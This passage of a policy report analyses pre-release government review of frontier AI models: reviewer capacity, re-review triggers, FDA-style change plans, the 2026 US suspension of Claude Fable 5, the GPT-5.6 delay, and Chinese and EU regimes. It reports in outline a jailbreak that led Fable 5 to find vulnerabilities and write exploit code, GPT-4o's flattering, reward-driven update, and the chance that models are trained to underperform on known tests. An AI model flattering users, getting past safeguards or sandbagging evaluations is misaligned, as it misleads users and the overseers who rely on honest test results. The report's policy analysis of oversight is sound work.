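Two teams could finish 24 thirty-day reviews a year, fewer than the 32 submissions. The backlog would reach eight models by the end of the first year, and a developer submitting then would wait about four months for a review to begin. Three teams could finish 36 reviews, but they would be busy 89% of the time and would need months to clear a cluster of submissions. A fourth team would cut the wait from 37 days to 5. If each review took 45 days, four teams would have almost exactly the capacity they need, with no slack to make up for time lost in quiet weeks, so the queue would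 keep growing.

Actual waits could be shorter if developers booked their slots in advance, or longer if they kept releasing models in clusters. If each team needed 20 specialists, five teams would need 100 people, or two-thirds of the technical staff that IFP's $84 million plan for CAISI could pay for. Those people would have no time left to develop the tests that are still missing.

An agency could also split each review among its teams, which would make each answer quicker but would not make up for missing staff. Suppose three teams examine the same model side by side, one on hacking, one on biology and one on loss of control, and finish in 10 days instead of 30. The average number of reviews in progress falls to 0.9, and the average time from submission to answer falls from about 67 days to about 51, but the three teams can still finish only 36 reviews a year. If they need two more days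 to compare their findings, they can finish only 30 a year and the backlog returns.

A reviewer could save more time by starting before the model is finished. Embedded evaluators with access to checkpoints could run most tests during training and leave a short check for the final version. That check would still need to be rigorous, because abilities can appear late in training, as Astra's control over its written reasoning did.

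All these figures depend on the number of submissions. If each of the 44 models had needed its own review, the four developers would have submitted about 50 a year, and even four teams doing 30-day reviews could not have kept up. Reviewing only models trained with more than a set amount of computation can reduce the number a lot, though not always sensibly. Epoch roughly estimates that training took 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4, and calls these estimates speculative. By those estimates, the common 10²⁶ threshold would have covered Grok 4 and missed GPT-5, which scored higher on Epoch's index.

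### What counts as a new model

Developers change their models in many ways, and several of them could matter to a reviewer.

- **Further training.** A developer can keep training an existing model and release the result under a new version number or the old one.
- **A new tool.** The weights stay the same, but the model can now run code, browse the web or control a computer.
- **A longer working time.** A model that had to stop after an hour may now work unattended for days. OpenAI found failures in its long-running model that its existing tests had missed.
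- **A changed filter.** Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.2 blocks about 55% fewer legitimate requests than Fable 5.1, according to TecAdmin. If the filter has become more accurate, nothing is lost. If Anthropic has simply made it more lenient, more harmful requests get through too. The 55% figure fits both explanations.
- **A price cut.** Fable 5.2 also costs 20% less than Fable 5.1. Cheaper use means more attempts for the same money. If an attack works once in 100 tries, 50 tries give a 39% chance of at least one success, and 100 tries give 63%.

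Even a small improvement from training can have a large practical effect. In *2026 in LLMs (so far)*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, both released in November 2025, as incremental improvements that made coding agents reliable enough for daily use. On Epoch's index, GPT-5.1 scored 149.84 and its predecessor, GPT-5, scored 150.00, so a regulator watching general scores would have seen no jump. This is one programmer's opinion, and he credits the coding tools as well as the models, so a reviewer who tested the model without those tools could also have missed the change.

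#### The proposed triggers

Anthropic's June framework would require a developer to publish a new system card when it puts certain covered models on general access. The requirement would apply if, in one of the four catastrophic risk categories, the model is materially more capable than any covered model the company has deployed before, or has materially weaker safeguards than an earlier model of comparable or greater ability. The framework would not require approval in these cases, but a legislature could require a review under the same conditions.

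It handles further training and weaker filters reasonably well. A new tool or a longer working time is less clear, because someone would have to decide whether "more capable" refers to the weights or the whole product. It does not cover a price cut.

Small updates can also escape review, because the trigger compares each new model with the developer's most capable earlier model, whether or not anyone reviewed that one. If a regulator treated gains of less than 5% as immaterial, a developer could make five updates of 4% each and end up 22% ahead of the last reviewed version without setting off the trigger. Comparing each update with the last reviewed version would solve this. Anthropic's six-monthly risk reports, which must discuss material changes, would eventually reveal the accumulated gain, but at one release every eight weeks, three more models could be on sale by then.

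The words "general access" leave another gap, because a limited release might not need a system card. Anthropic, for example, sells Claude Mythos 5.2, which is Fable 5.2 with fewer cybersecurity and biology safeguards, only to organisations it has verified and to some enterprise customers through a security product. Vetting customers is a sensible precaution, but under this wording the developer would do the vetting and no outsider would look at the weaker safeguards.

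Other triggers are looser. OpenAI's blueprint calls for "clear thresholds" for retesting later versions but leaves others to set them. The FRONTIER Act requires a new report after a substantial modification. The broadest test, in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, is whether the earlier reports still reasonably apply. A broad test can catch a new tool or a strange change in behaviour, but its value depends on who applies it. The developer always applies the trigger first, because nobody else knows the model has changed. A regulator could make the developer's decisions easier to check by requiring it to log every change to a covered model and giving officials a few days to call a change in for review, though most changes would need no action.

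The law also has to specify whether approval applies to the weights or to the product. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share a base model, The Decoder reports, and Fable 5 adds safeguards. When one of its filters trips, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic says this affects fewer than 5% of sessions, while the testing firm Artificial Analysis measured about 8% of tasks. Fable 5 as customers use it is therefore two models and a set of filters, any of which Anthropic could change separately. To avoid duplicate work, a reviewer could test the shared weights for dangerous abilities once and then test each product's safeguards.

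### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the main model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users at the time. Users soon noticed that it praised bad ideas and agreed with almost anything they wrote. OpenAI later acknowledged that the model had also validated people's doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. On 27 April the company changed the model's standing instructions as a stopgap, and the next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

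OpenAI explained the failure in a post on 2 May. The update combined several changes that had each looked useful, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often give a thumbs-up to an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Results from the standard tests and a small user trial looked good. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update. It later called that the wrong decision.

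The update would not have met either condition of Anthropic's trigger, because it did not make GPT-4o materially better at hacking or designing weapons, and OpenAI had not weakened its filters. Even if an agency had tested the update for catastrophic risks, it would probably have passed. Legislators might accept this, because flattery is very different from the harms in the FRONTIER Act, and a regulator that checked every change to a model's personality would have little time for anything else.

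The cause is more worrying than the flattery. A modest change to the training rewards altered the model's behaviour in a way nobody had tested for. A similar change could make a model more willing to help with an attack, and the developer might not discover this, because it would see no reason to repeat its full safety tests for a minor update. A review trigger based on test results doesn't work if nobody runs the tests. Regulators could add a trigger based on what the developer did, such as changing the training rewards, and require a fixed set of behaviour tests each time.

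OpenAI limited the harm in this case by reversing the update quickly, about three days after release. Any rule on updates should therefore let a developer return to an approved version at once. If every change had needed approval, OpenAI would have had to wait for permission to add its stopgap instructions while the flattering version stayed in use.

### Approving changes in advance

The FDA has had a milder version of this problem with medical devices that use AI. The maker of software that looks for strokes in brain scans will want to retrain it as more scans become available. Under the ordinary rules, a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness needs a new submission. In December 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to approve a device together with a predetermined change control plan, which lists changes the manufacturer intends to make. A manufacturer that follows the plan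 can make those changes without a new submission.

The FDA's guidance of December 2024 describes three parts to a plan. The manufacturer lists the specific changes it intends to make. It then sets out a protocol covering the data, the retraining method, the tests and their pass marks, and how the update will reach users. Finally, it assesses the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how it will limit the risks. The maker of the stroke software might commit to retraining on images from a new brand of scanner, and to releasing the update only if it still finds at least 90% of strokes in scans not used in training. The plan would not cover an update that found 88%. The device also has to keep its intended use, so the manufacturer could not turn the stroke detector into a tumour detector this way.

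Parts of this would transfer well to a language model. OpenAI could have submitted a plan with Astra that covered new filters, faster processing and repairs for newly discovered jailbreaks. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks, so the plan might have required every update to refuse at least 90% of a set that CAISI kept secret. With 1,000 requests in that set, the margin of error would be about 1.7 percentage points either way, too wide to tell a model that refuses 91% from one that refuses 89%. With 5,000, it would be about 0.8 points. Passing would also mean less as attackers invented new jailbreaks, so CAISI would have to keep adding to the set.

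The method works much less well for further training. A stroke detector has one intended use, and its maker can say what retraining should improve. General training can change many abilities at once, including some the developer did not mean to change, and a plan cannot list changes that nobody expects. A plan written before Astra's reinforcement learning would probably not have included a test of the model's control over its reasoning.

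OpenAI could have released its April GPT-4o update while fully complying with an FDA-style plan. Such a plan could easily have allowed "improvements to tone and helpfulness" as long as the standard tests and a user trial showed no decline, and the update met both conditions. A test for flattery would have stopped it, but somebody would have had to think of that test when writing the plan.

Advance approval is therefore best suited to changes that leave the model's weights fixed, with a new review when the developer trains the model on new kinds of tasks or gives it substantially more independence. Even this limited use would shorten the queue. If plans covered 18 of the 50 models a year in the broader count, the agency would be back to 32 full reviews, which four teams could handle with a short wait. It would still have to audit some of the changes developers made under their plans, since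 the developers would be running the tests themselves.

### When the deadline passes

However an agency organises its work, it will sometimes run out of time. OpenAI's blueprint and the Gottheimer-Lawler bill would then let the developer release the model. The alternative is to hold the model until the review ends.

Under a release rule, a missed deadline exposes the public to risk that nobody outside the developer has assessed. In the earlier example, suppose a review takes 30 days and the deadline is also 30 days, so that a model gets a complete review only if a team is free when it arrives. About 30% of models would go on sale without a complete review if there were three teams, 17% if there were four, and 8% if there were five. Officials could shorten some reviews to cover more models, but the tests would be weaker. As Khan puts it, the gate in OpenAI's plan binds only in proportion to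 CAISI's capacity.

A release rule also gives developers a reason to use up the time. They could submit several models in the same week, or be slow to provide a working copy without safeguards. OpenAI's blueprint makes no exception for delays the developer causes. Legislators could fix this by starting the clock only when the agency confirms it has everything it needs, and stopping it whenever the developer is late with an answer.

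A hold rule hurts both the developer and its customers. TechRadar's *Teams are moving to new models* (2026) describes data from Vercel, a company that gives software developers access to many models through one gateway. Use of a typical model peaked within four weeks of launch, with a half-life of about six weeks. A hold may only delay that peak and the sales that come with it, but a rival may release something better in the meantime. Vercel's customers can switch models easily, so its figures probably exaggerate how quickly a bank or a hospital would switch. Customers also have to wait for the improvement. OpenAI found that weekly requests to its frontier models rose 3.5 times per active business user between April and November, while requests to all its models rose 1.4 times. This suggests that business customers want the strongest models, though OpenAI has an interest in that finding.

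Holding back a model's release does not remove the risk inside the company, because the developer can keep using the model, including to build the next one, unless the law also covers internal deployment. A long review queue would also widen the gap between the models developers have and those available to everyone else, including people who defend computer systems.

If Congress underfunded CAISI under a release rule, more models would go out unexamined, and no company would lose a sale. Under a hold rule, the same shortage would delay every developer's products, giving companies a strong reason to lobby for more reviewers or offer to pay for them through fees. Companies would also have a reason to press officials for quick approvals or ask the White House for an exemption. CAISI's recent history suggests that this pressure would be hard to resist.

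The earlier calculation for a single reviewer can help choose between the rules. A model should be released only if the probability that it is dangerous is below B / (B + H), where B is the benefit of releasing a safe model and H is the harm from releasing a dangerous one. Until a review is finished, the agency knows little more about a model than what is typical of its kind. For an approved model with a new filter, the probability will usually be below the limit, so release is a reasonable default. For a model that its developer has placed at the Critical level for cybersecurity, it probably won't be, so the model should be held by default.

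Developers would still have a reason to place their models just below the line. An agency could reduce the temptation by making the hold less burdensome. It could let a small group of vetted customers use the model during the review, as OpenAI did voluntarily with Astra's most advanced cyber abilities, and widen access as each part of the review ended.

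## What happened when governments controlled releases

Congress has not yet decided whether a model must wait for its review to finish before release, but the Trump administration restricted models in 2026. In June, Commerce Department restrictions led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5, and two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. China and the EU already had laws on AI. Chinese regulators decide whether a company may offer a chatbot to the public, while EU officials can act against a model but don't approve it before release.

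### The executive order of 2 June

In May 2026 CAISI signed voluntary testing agreements with three developers, while the administration also considered compulsory tests and Hassett talked about an order modeled on drug regulation. Trump planned to sign a broad order on 21 May but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects" of it. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) mentions reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, and other technology leaders had called the president.

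Trump signed a narrower version on 2 June, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave agencies 60 days to build a classified test of how well models can hack, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models score high enough to be "covered frontier models". It also required the agencies to design a voluntary framework with developers, under which a developer could ask whether its model was covered, give the government access to it, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who would get it early.

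The access lasts up to 30 days and comes before the developer's planned release of the model to those other partners. General sale may come even later, so the 30 days are not a waiting period before public release, although people often describe them that way.

The order sets no standard that a model must meet before release. The classified test determines only whether the order covers a model, and the order gives officials no new power to act if they find something alarming during the 30 days. The test also measures only hacking ability, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not be covered on that basis alone.

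The government wanted early access for more than safety checks. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists the administration's aims as stronger cybersecurity, protection of critical infrastructure and continued American leadership in AI. The order also directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. These organizations could then find flaws in their own systems before attackers had similar tools.

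Section 3(c) of Trump's order states that nothing in section 3 authorises compulsory licensing or preclearance of new models. This limits only what agencies can do under section 3, and section 5 preserves the powers that other laws give them. Section 5 also denies companies any right to enforce the order in court. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used a power from a different law.

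### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released two models on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards against hacking and sensitive biology, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a few partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity. Some accounts of that summer confuse Mythos 5 with Mythos Preview, an earlier model that Anthropic itself had restricted in April.

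Anthropic had already worked with the US government, UK AISI and private testers, who spent thousands of hours trying to get past Fable 5's safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that a person close to the company told Reuters the government had approved the release, but that claim comes only from Anthropic's side.

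Amazon researchers then reported that they had got round Fable 5's safeguards. They prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of the report, and on 12 June Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Under threat of criminal and civil penalties, Anthropic now needed a licence before any foreign national anywhere in the world, including its own staff, could use either model. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

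#### The stated ground

Reports differ on how much Lutnick explained in the letter. According to a Bloomberg report reprinted by NewsTimes (2026), the letter gave no basis for the restrictions beyond a reference to laws on technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence. Reuters, which also saw the letter, reported that Lutnick noted a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. Both accounts could be right if he named a danger but gave no evidence for it.

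Anthropic replied the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It argued that applying this standard to all developers would stop nearly all new releases, because none can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. It still supported letting the government block unsafe releases, but under a statute with a fair and transparent process.

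Administration officials also complained that Anthropic had failed to respond seriously when Amazon raised its concerns, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

Anthropic later tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report and described the results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the one exploit. In the earlier calculation of when to release a model, H should include only the danger a new model adds, and on this evidence the Amazon technique added almost none.

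Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, though anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the comparison. The comparison covers only what the Amazon researchers did. Officials could reasonably have worried that someone more skilled would extend the technique, and Anthropic's tests don't rule that out. If the government had evidence of that danger, it has not published it.

#### The legal power

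Commerce relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows it to control emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. Export rules normally apply when a product, software or technical information leaves the country, or when a foreign national inside the country receives it (a "deemed export"). Fable 5's customers send requests to a server and get text back without receiving the model, so experts doubted that the rules covered it.

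Anthropic complied and negotiated, which left the legal question open. A lawsuit would have been difficult anyway, because Congress exempted export control decisions from most of the ordinary court review of federal agencies.

Others objected on the company's behalf. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. In an 18 June letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), members of Congress told Lutnick that the action appeared to be a significant new use of export controls and raised questions for the whole industry.

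#### The terms of return

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 back for organisations listed in an annex to his letter, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Mythos 5 returned first even though it had fewer safeguards. That makes sense if officials cared mainly about who could use it, because they could check a short list of organisations but not the whole public.

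On 30 June Lutnick lifted the controls on both models, 18 days after he imposed them, and Fable 5 returned to customers the next day. He based the decision on an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. He also wrote that the government had spent two weeks ensuring Fable had "alignment" with US interests, as Bove (2026) reports in Fortune. Another developer could not learn from either phrase what its model would have to do to pass.

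Anthropic agreed to work with the government on protocols for these and future models and to inform it of malicious activity, according to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman (2026) of Reuters. It also promised to look for and deal with security risks proactively, according to DW. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the licence if circumstances changed or if Anthropic broke its commitments. The executive order had provided only for access, but Anthropic separately offered earlier access to its strongest models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside government testers, and a large allocation of computing power.

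The change Anthropic described was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests to the model. It blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, but it also stops more harmless requests during ordinary coding. According to Anthropic, CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If they were right about the old ones, it is hard to see why the model had to come off the market.

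The remedy is also a poor match for the stated concern. Lutnick's letter was about foreign military intelligence, but a classifier screens requests without identifying who makes them, so it would reduce help with hacking for everyone, including Chinese intelligence officers. An American export licence also cannot stop those officers from using Chinese models such as Kimi K2.7. Isaac Harris of the Frontier Security Institute, a nonprofit, told Reuters that it was still unclear how the administration would handle equally dangerous Chinese models with weaker safeguards.

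#### A missing measure of severity

Nobody had an agreed way to judge how serious Amazon's finding was. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It proposes four scores for a jailbreak:

- how far it takes the user beyond tools that already exist
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
- how little work it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily someone else could find or obtain it

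Reviewers would still need a rule for combining the scores. On a scale of 1 to 5, they might give the Amazon technique 1 for added capability (weaker models could do the same), 2 for breadth, 5 for ease (the prompt was very simple), and 2 for availability. The average, 2.5, would hardly justify an emergency order. If the highest score decided the rating, the technique would count as the worst kind of jailbreak. The developers drafting the framework would probably prefer the average, so a government that adopts the framework should choose the rule itself.

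The suspension is poor evidence of how a statute would work, because most of the proposed laws would have required more of Lutnick. Under the FRONTIER Act, he would have needed to find an imminent catastrophic risk and, if Anthropic asked for a hearing, support that finding with evidence. Anthropic's later draft bill would have required his department to persuade a federal judge. The evidence made public so far would probably not have met either standard.

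If Reuters' source is right, the government approved Fable 5, then reversed itself three days after launch because of new evidence. Any statutory reviewer would also receive reports like Amazon's, probably within days of every major release, and would need a rule for when to reopen a decision.

### The delay of GPT-5.6

OpenAI previewed its plans for GPT-5.6 with officials before the launch. On 26 June, the same day Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 back, OpenAI released the model only to a small group of trusted partners and told the government who was taking part. It said the government had requested this. Altman called it "bad news" and wrote that the company had planned an open launch.

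According to *AISN #77*, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), the limited preview gave the government time to assess the model's capabilities. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared a broad launch, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public the next day. The delay lasted 13 days, a little over a quarter of the seven weeks that a typical leading model stays ahead.

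The government did not publish a standard, a test result or a reason for its approval. It is also unclear whether OpenAI changed anything. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complains that nobody knows what made GPT-5.6 or Fable 5 too dangerous to release, or what would have made them safe enough.

OpenAI could legally have refused the request. But Fable 5 was still off the market, and the government had just shown that it could remove a rival's product in an evening. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that this threat made the request compulsory in practice. The progressive think tank has no direct evidence of OpenAI's motives, and OpenAI had other reasons to cooperate, including a defence contract and a planned stock-market listing. The inference is still strong, because few companies would risk angering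 the government two weeks after an order like the one Anthropic received.

The delay resembles the hold rule in the last section, with a group of vetted customers using the model while the review continues. It suggests that such a review can take less than two weeks when the developer cooperates. But officials were dealing with very few models, and OpenAI told the government that such reviews were not sustainable. Without published findings, outsiders can't judge whether officials seriously examined the model during those 13 days or simply let the time pass.

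### The framework that the government did not publish

The order's 60 days ended on 1 August. A few days before, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) listed open questions, including how the review would work, which models it would cover and whether it was really voluntary. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House planned to discuss it with companies the next day. CBS News reported on 10 September that the framework was still unpublished, and it remained so in mid-October.

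There is a fair argument for keeping the test questions secret. If developers knew the questions in a classified hacking test, they could train a model to do badly on them, and foreign governments could learn what American officials worry about. That argument doesn't apply to who decides, how long they have, or what happens to a model that fails the review, all of which FRONTIER Act-style legislation would put in a public law.

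#### GPT-6 Astra

Astra was the first obvious candidate for the finished framework. OpenAI announced on 7 August, four days after the White House official's confirmation, that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in the model, and released it on 3 September. The 27 days between the announcement and the release don't show how long a government review took, because OpenAI was also strengthening and testing its own safeguards during that time.

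The government has not published an account of its review of Astra. CAISI, now CAISSI, stopped releasing its regular assessments, according to Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*. OpenAI's system card and blog posts are therefore the main public record, and the public cannot tell whether officials asked for a change or disagreed with OpenAI about the monitoring problem.

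OpenAI's staged release, with selected organisations first, looks like the trusted-partner stage in the executive order. A cautious developer might also do this voluntarily with its first model at the Critical level. The order allows for both explanations, since it has developers and officials choose the early partners jointly.

#### UK AISI's place in the queue

The administration also reportedly asked American developers to keep new models from UK AISI until US officials had finished their own tests. The request is understandable on security grounds. A model that can break into hardened systems is valuable to any intelligence service, and the government may want to know what it can do before another country, even a close ally, has it.

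This weakens the kind of second check that exposed Astra's supply chain attacks. Suppose a developer plans to release a model 30 days after finishing it. If US tests take 25 days, UK AISI has five days to test it. If they take all 30, UK AISI gets the model when customers do, too late for its findings to affect the release.

It is unclear whether the American request kept UK AISI from finishing its tests of Astra, since developers often have their own reasons for giving testers little time. A statute could avoid the problem by letting both bodies test at the same time under a security agreement.

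#### Since October

In early October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Federal policy was still mostly voluntary in late November. Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* describes it as a mixture of government cybersecurity evaluations and the White House accord.

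Developers kept releasing models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, according to Zvi's *AI #195*. Because the framework and CAISSI's assessments are unpublished, outsiders cannot check whether the government reviewed either model or how long any review took. On 17 November Representative Gottheimer argued that voluntary testing could not replace national security oversight. He added that private testers lacked the capacity and the security clearances to do the government's job, according to MeriTalk.

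### What the critics got right

Cato and the Center for American Progress disagree about most regulation, but both describe the events of the summer as licensing in disguise. Cato opposes FDA-style approval but thinks it would be better than what happened. The FDA must decide on technical grounds tied to specific risks, give reasons and hear appeals, and it is subject to congressional oversight. Anthropic had to negotiate in private, and the public learned about the alleged jailbreak from the company and the press.

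Cato also claims that companies which avoid the voluntary tests will probably face retaliation. The Fable case doesn't support this claim, because Anthropic had taken part in testing before release. According to the administration, Anthropic's mistake was responding poorly to a complaint afterwards. This is arguably worse for developers, because cooperating with the tests did not protect Anthropic.

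The Center for American Progress worries most about abuse. It suggests that an administration could secretly choose the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner but not the Democratic one, or delay one company's model while approving the model of a rival in which the president's family had invested. It offers no evidence that either has happened. But the administration had a dispute with Anthropic before June, in which the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Lutnick may have acted purely on security grounds, but without published reasons, nobody can show that he did.

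The Center accepts that another administration might have taken similar action, and that presidents may need a clear temporary power to restrict a model. It wants that power to come with compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. The government's best defence is probably that no such law existed. If Amazon's researchers had found a universal jailbreak in a model with hundreds of millions of users, officials could not have waited for Congress, and a blunt export order would have been better than nothing.

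The table sets out what is publicly known about each intervention.

| Model | Standard | Who judged | Time | What changed | What the developer still decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | "Diversion risks", with no published threshold | Commerce Secretary | Controls lasted 18 days | New classifier; promises to the government | How to build the filter and how many harmless requests to block |
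| Claude Mythos 5 | The same | Commerce Secretary, who listed the permitted users | 14 days for listed organisations, 18 for the rest of the controls | Who could use it, at first | How to restore access for the listed users |
| GPT-5.6 | None published | The administration; no named official | 13 days | Nothing made public | Whether to accept the request |
| GPT-6 Astra | Unpublished framework | NSA decides whether a model is covered; the rest is not public | Not public | Not public | Safeguards, and the conclusion that they were sufficient |

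Even when the government intervened most forcefully, Anthropic proposed the safeguards, officials and their testers looked at them, and Lutnick accepted them. A statutory agency would probably work in much the same way, because the developer knows its filters better than anyone else. The difference would be whether the agency had to explain why the safeguards were enough.

### China's compulsory filing

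China has had a form of pre-approval since 15 August 2023, when its Interim Measures for generative AI services took effect. The measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China. A service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people needs a security assessment and a filing with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. In practice, this requirement covers almost every public chatbot.

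The CAC treats a completed filing as a condition of launching a generative AI service, whereas China's earlier rules on recommendation algorithms let companies file within 10 working days after starting a service. The Chinese system for generative AI is therefore stricter than the word "filing" suggests, and the American system is also stricter than its name.

The process has four steps:

1. The company, or an assessor it hires, checks the training data and the model's answers against a technical standard.
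2. It sends the results to the CAC's provincial office, along with material such as its rules for labelling data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions.
3. The provincial office reviews the documents and questions the model itself. It then passes the application to the central CAC, which can test the model again.
4. If the CAC is satisfied, the service gets a filing number and appears on a public list.

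The standard is Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service, a document from February 2024. It lists 31 risks, including subversion of state power, discrimination, and breaches of privacy and commercial secrets, and sets numerical pass marks. A national standard based on it took effect in November 2025.

| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
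| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, screened by keywords and classifiers | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to questions on all 31 risks | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses no more than 5% |

The rule in the last row is a good one for American officials to borrow, because it stops a company from passing by making its model refuse everything. Its test questions include ordinary ones about China's political system, history and culture. Anthropic accepted more false alarms on harmless coding when it tightened Fable 5's classifier in June, and no public rule limited how many.

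The pass marks are less precise than they look. A model that refuses 93% of forbidden questions overall falls short of the 95% standard, but it would still pass a test of 300 questions about one time in ten. The company runs the test first, so it can also adjust the model and retest until it passes.

#### Numbers and speed

The first chatbots to open to the public, including Baidu's Ernie Bot, did so on 31 August 2023, about two weeks after the measures took effect. Baidu had shown Ernie Bot to invited users in March. By the end of 2024 the CAC had counted 302 completed filings. The 238 from that year averaged more than four a week, compared with the 32 submissions a year assumed in the last section for American frontier models.

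Some of those services were small or served a single industry, so the workloads differ. The CAC also keeps the queue shorter by requiring only a lighter registration with the local office when a company builds an application on a model that already has a filing.

The process has been less smooth for individual companies. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that officials were asking models large batches of questions, many on political subjects, as part of the review. An employee at one company told the newspaper that its model had failed the first time for unclear reasons and that the process took months. The standard includes numerical criteria, but officials do not publish their own questions, and the CAC publishes the successful filings but not the failures or the reasons for them.

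#### What the tests leave out

The tests mostly examine what a model says, and the pass marks don't measure whether it can break into a computer or help with a weapon. A 90% pass mark is workable for testing what a model says, since one offensive answer does limited damage. It would be nearly useless for testing dangerous abilities, because a model could pass while giving 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000, and a hacker may need only one.

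The measures also do not cover internal use. They have not stopped Chinese developers such as DeepSeek from publishing model weights that anyone can download, including people abroad whom the CAC's content rules do not protect.

China is therefore good evidence that a government can require permission before launch without ending the supply of new models, since Chinese companies have stayed close behind the American ones under this system. It is weak evidence that approval would prevent catastrophes, because the CAC was mainly testing models' political answers, and a regulator can hire people to read those far more easily than people who can judge a model like Astra. It also provides little evidence about fairness, since Chinese companies have no independent court where they can challenge the regulator.

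### The European Union's duties without permission

The EU's AI Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained powers to enforce them a year later. Developers have to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source models.

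The heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in most American bills. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will, which can happen well before release. The developer may argue that its model doesn't pose systemic risks, and the Commission decides. Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, including with adversarial tests, reduce the risks they find, secure the models and report serious incidents.

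OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, while Meta refused. Under its safety chapter, a developer gives the European Commission's AI Office a report on each model's risks and safeguards by the time the model goes on the market. The AI Office doesn't have to approve the report, so this is notification with substantial evidence, and the developer judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

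The EU's AI Act treats some other products more strictly than general-purpose models. Makers of high-risk AI systems, such as tools for sorting job applications, will have to complete a conformity assessment before sale, though most will be allowed to do it themselves. These rules are now due to apply in December 2027 at the earliest. So the EU considered checks before sale but chose supervision for general-purpose models.

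If Amazon's report had gone to the AI Office with its present powers, the process would have been slower and more predictable than Lutnick's letter. The office could have demanded documents from Anthropic and, if those were not enough, run its own evaluation of the model. It could then have asked Anthropic to add safeguards or, in a serious case, to restrict or withdraw the model. Before asking, it could have opened a structured dialogue in which Anthropic offered commitments much like those it made to Lutnick. Anthropic would have had a right to be heard, and the EU's Court of Justice could have reviewed any fine.

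That protects the developer, but the model would probably have stayed on sale during the dialogue. If there had been a real universal jailbreak, attackers would have been using it that whole time. The FRONTIER Act's provisional orders would let an official act quickly but require him to justify the action soon after.

The EU's powers over these models are too new for anyone to know whether the threat of withdrawal makes developers more careful before release. If it does, a legislature could get much of the benefit of approval without making developers wait in a queue. This is harder because the unit that evaluates models is small, and a developer that expects nobody to check its report has less reason to delay a release when it has doubts.

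## Decisions an approval would leave with the developer

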